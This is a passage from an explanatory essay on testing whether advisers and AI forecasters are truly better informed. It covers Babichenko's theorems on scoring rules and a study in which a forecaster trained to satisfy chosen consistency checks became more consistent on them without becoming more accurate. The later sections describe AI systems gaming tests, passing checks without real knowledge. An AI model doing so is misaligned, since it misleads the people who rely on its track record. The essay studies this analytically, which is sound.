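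Suppose a safe project always pays 2, and a risky one pays 3 or 1. On a third of days, both the decision-maker and the adviser prefer the safe project. On another third, both prefer the risky one, which then pays 3 in 80% of cases. On the remaining days the adviser recommends the risky project, but the decision-maker takes the safe one. Babichenko shows that two different situations fit this record:

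- The adviser knows more, and the risky project would have paid 3 on 80% of the days when they disagreed.
- The decision-maker knows more, and it would have paid 3 on only 40% of those days.

Nobody took the risky project on those days, so no amount of data can distinguish the two, even if both people are honest.

The public can do better if it and the adviser care only about winning the test. Babichenko constructs a score for the case where they choose at the same time. With two options, the public gains the payoff of the option it chooses if the adviser named the same one, and loses that amount otherwise. In the long run the better-informed side can always win. But the test leads to bad decisions. If everyone knows that one option pays 9 and the other 1, the public's best strategy is to take the better one only 10% of the time, because the adviser would respond to a predictable choice by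 naming the other option. The public's average payoff is then 1.8 instead of 9.

Babichenko proves that with two options, no test that adds up daily scores can both identify the better-informed side and always secure more than half of the best possible payoff. Tossing a coin already secures half. If one side acts after seeing the other's choice, no such test can identify the better-informed side, except in special cases. When the sides choose simultaneously, a test that doesn't simply add up daily scores can do better by comparing them on increasingly rare days, such as days 1, 4, 9 and 16, and rewarding good decisions on the rest.

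A simpler remedy is to ask both sides what will happen under the option the decision-maker takes. Alice can then compare their forecasts using squared errors, as she would with any two forecasters. For an AI adviser, this would mean recording a forecast for every option before the person chooses. But the record would test the AI only on chosen options, so if people always reject a certain kind of advice, Alice learns nothing about whether it was good.

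### Systems that nobody built to cheat

The theorems prove that Bob could pass a test without knowing anything, not that existing AI systems do this. Developers mostly train forecasting models to predict real events, and finding the lotteries in the proofs may take far more computation than any system has. The errors that Potash found, and those that Andrews and Sarkar found, also look more like confusion than strategy. In Andrews and Sarkar's tests, irrelevant details in the prompt could make the inconsistency ten times worse, and a forecaster trying to pass a consistency check wouldn't change its answer because of such details.

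This is a good reason not to treat every good record as a trick, but it applies best to questions whose answers can be checked. A model scored on its predictions of thousands of real events has to be accurate to do well. A forecast about 2050 can't be scored that way yet, so the target becomes whatever measure replaces the outcome, even if nobody intends this. If developers release the versions that score best on a consistency test, they will favour consistent models whether or not those models know more.

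Paleka and colleagues warn that training a model to be consistent could break the link between consistency and accuracy. They built a forecaster that corrects its answers to satisfy chosen consistency checks. It became more consistent on those checks, but not reliably on others, and its accuracy didn't reliably improve. Alice can learn something by keeping some types of check out of training, because a model that has learned only the types it trained on may fail the rest. This stops working once a model learns to be consistent in general, because it will then pass her new checks even where its forecasts are wrong.
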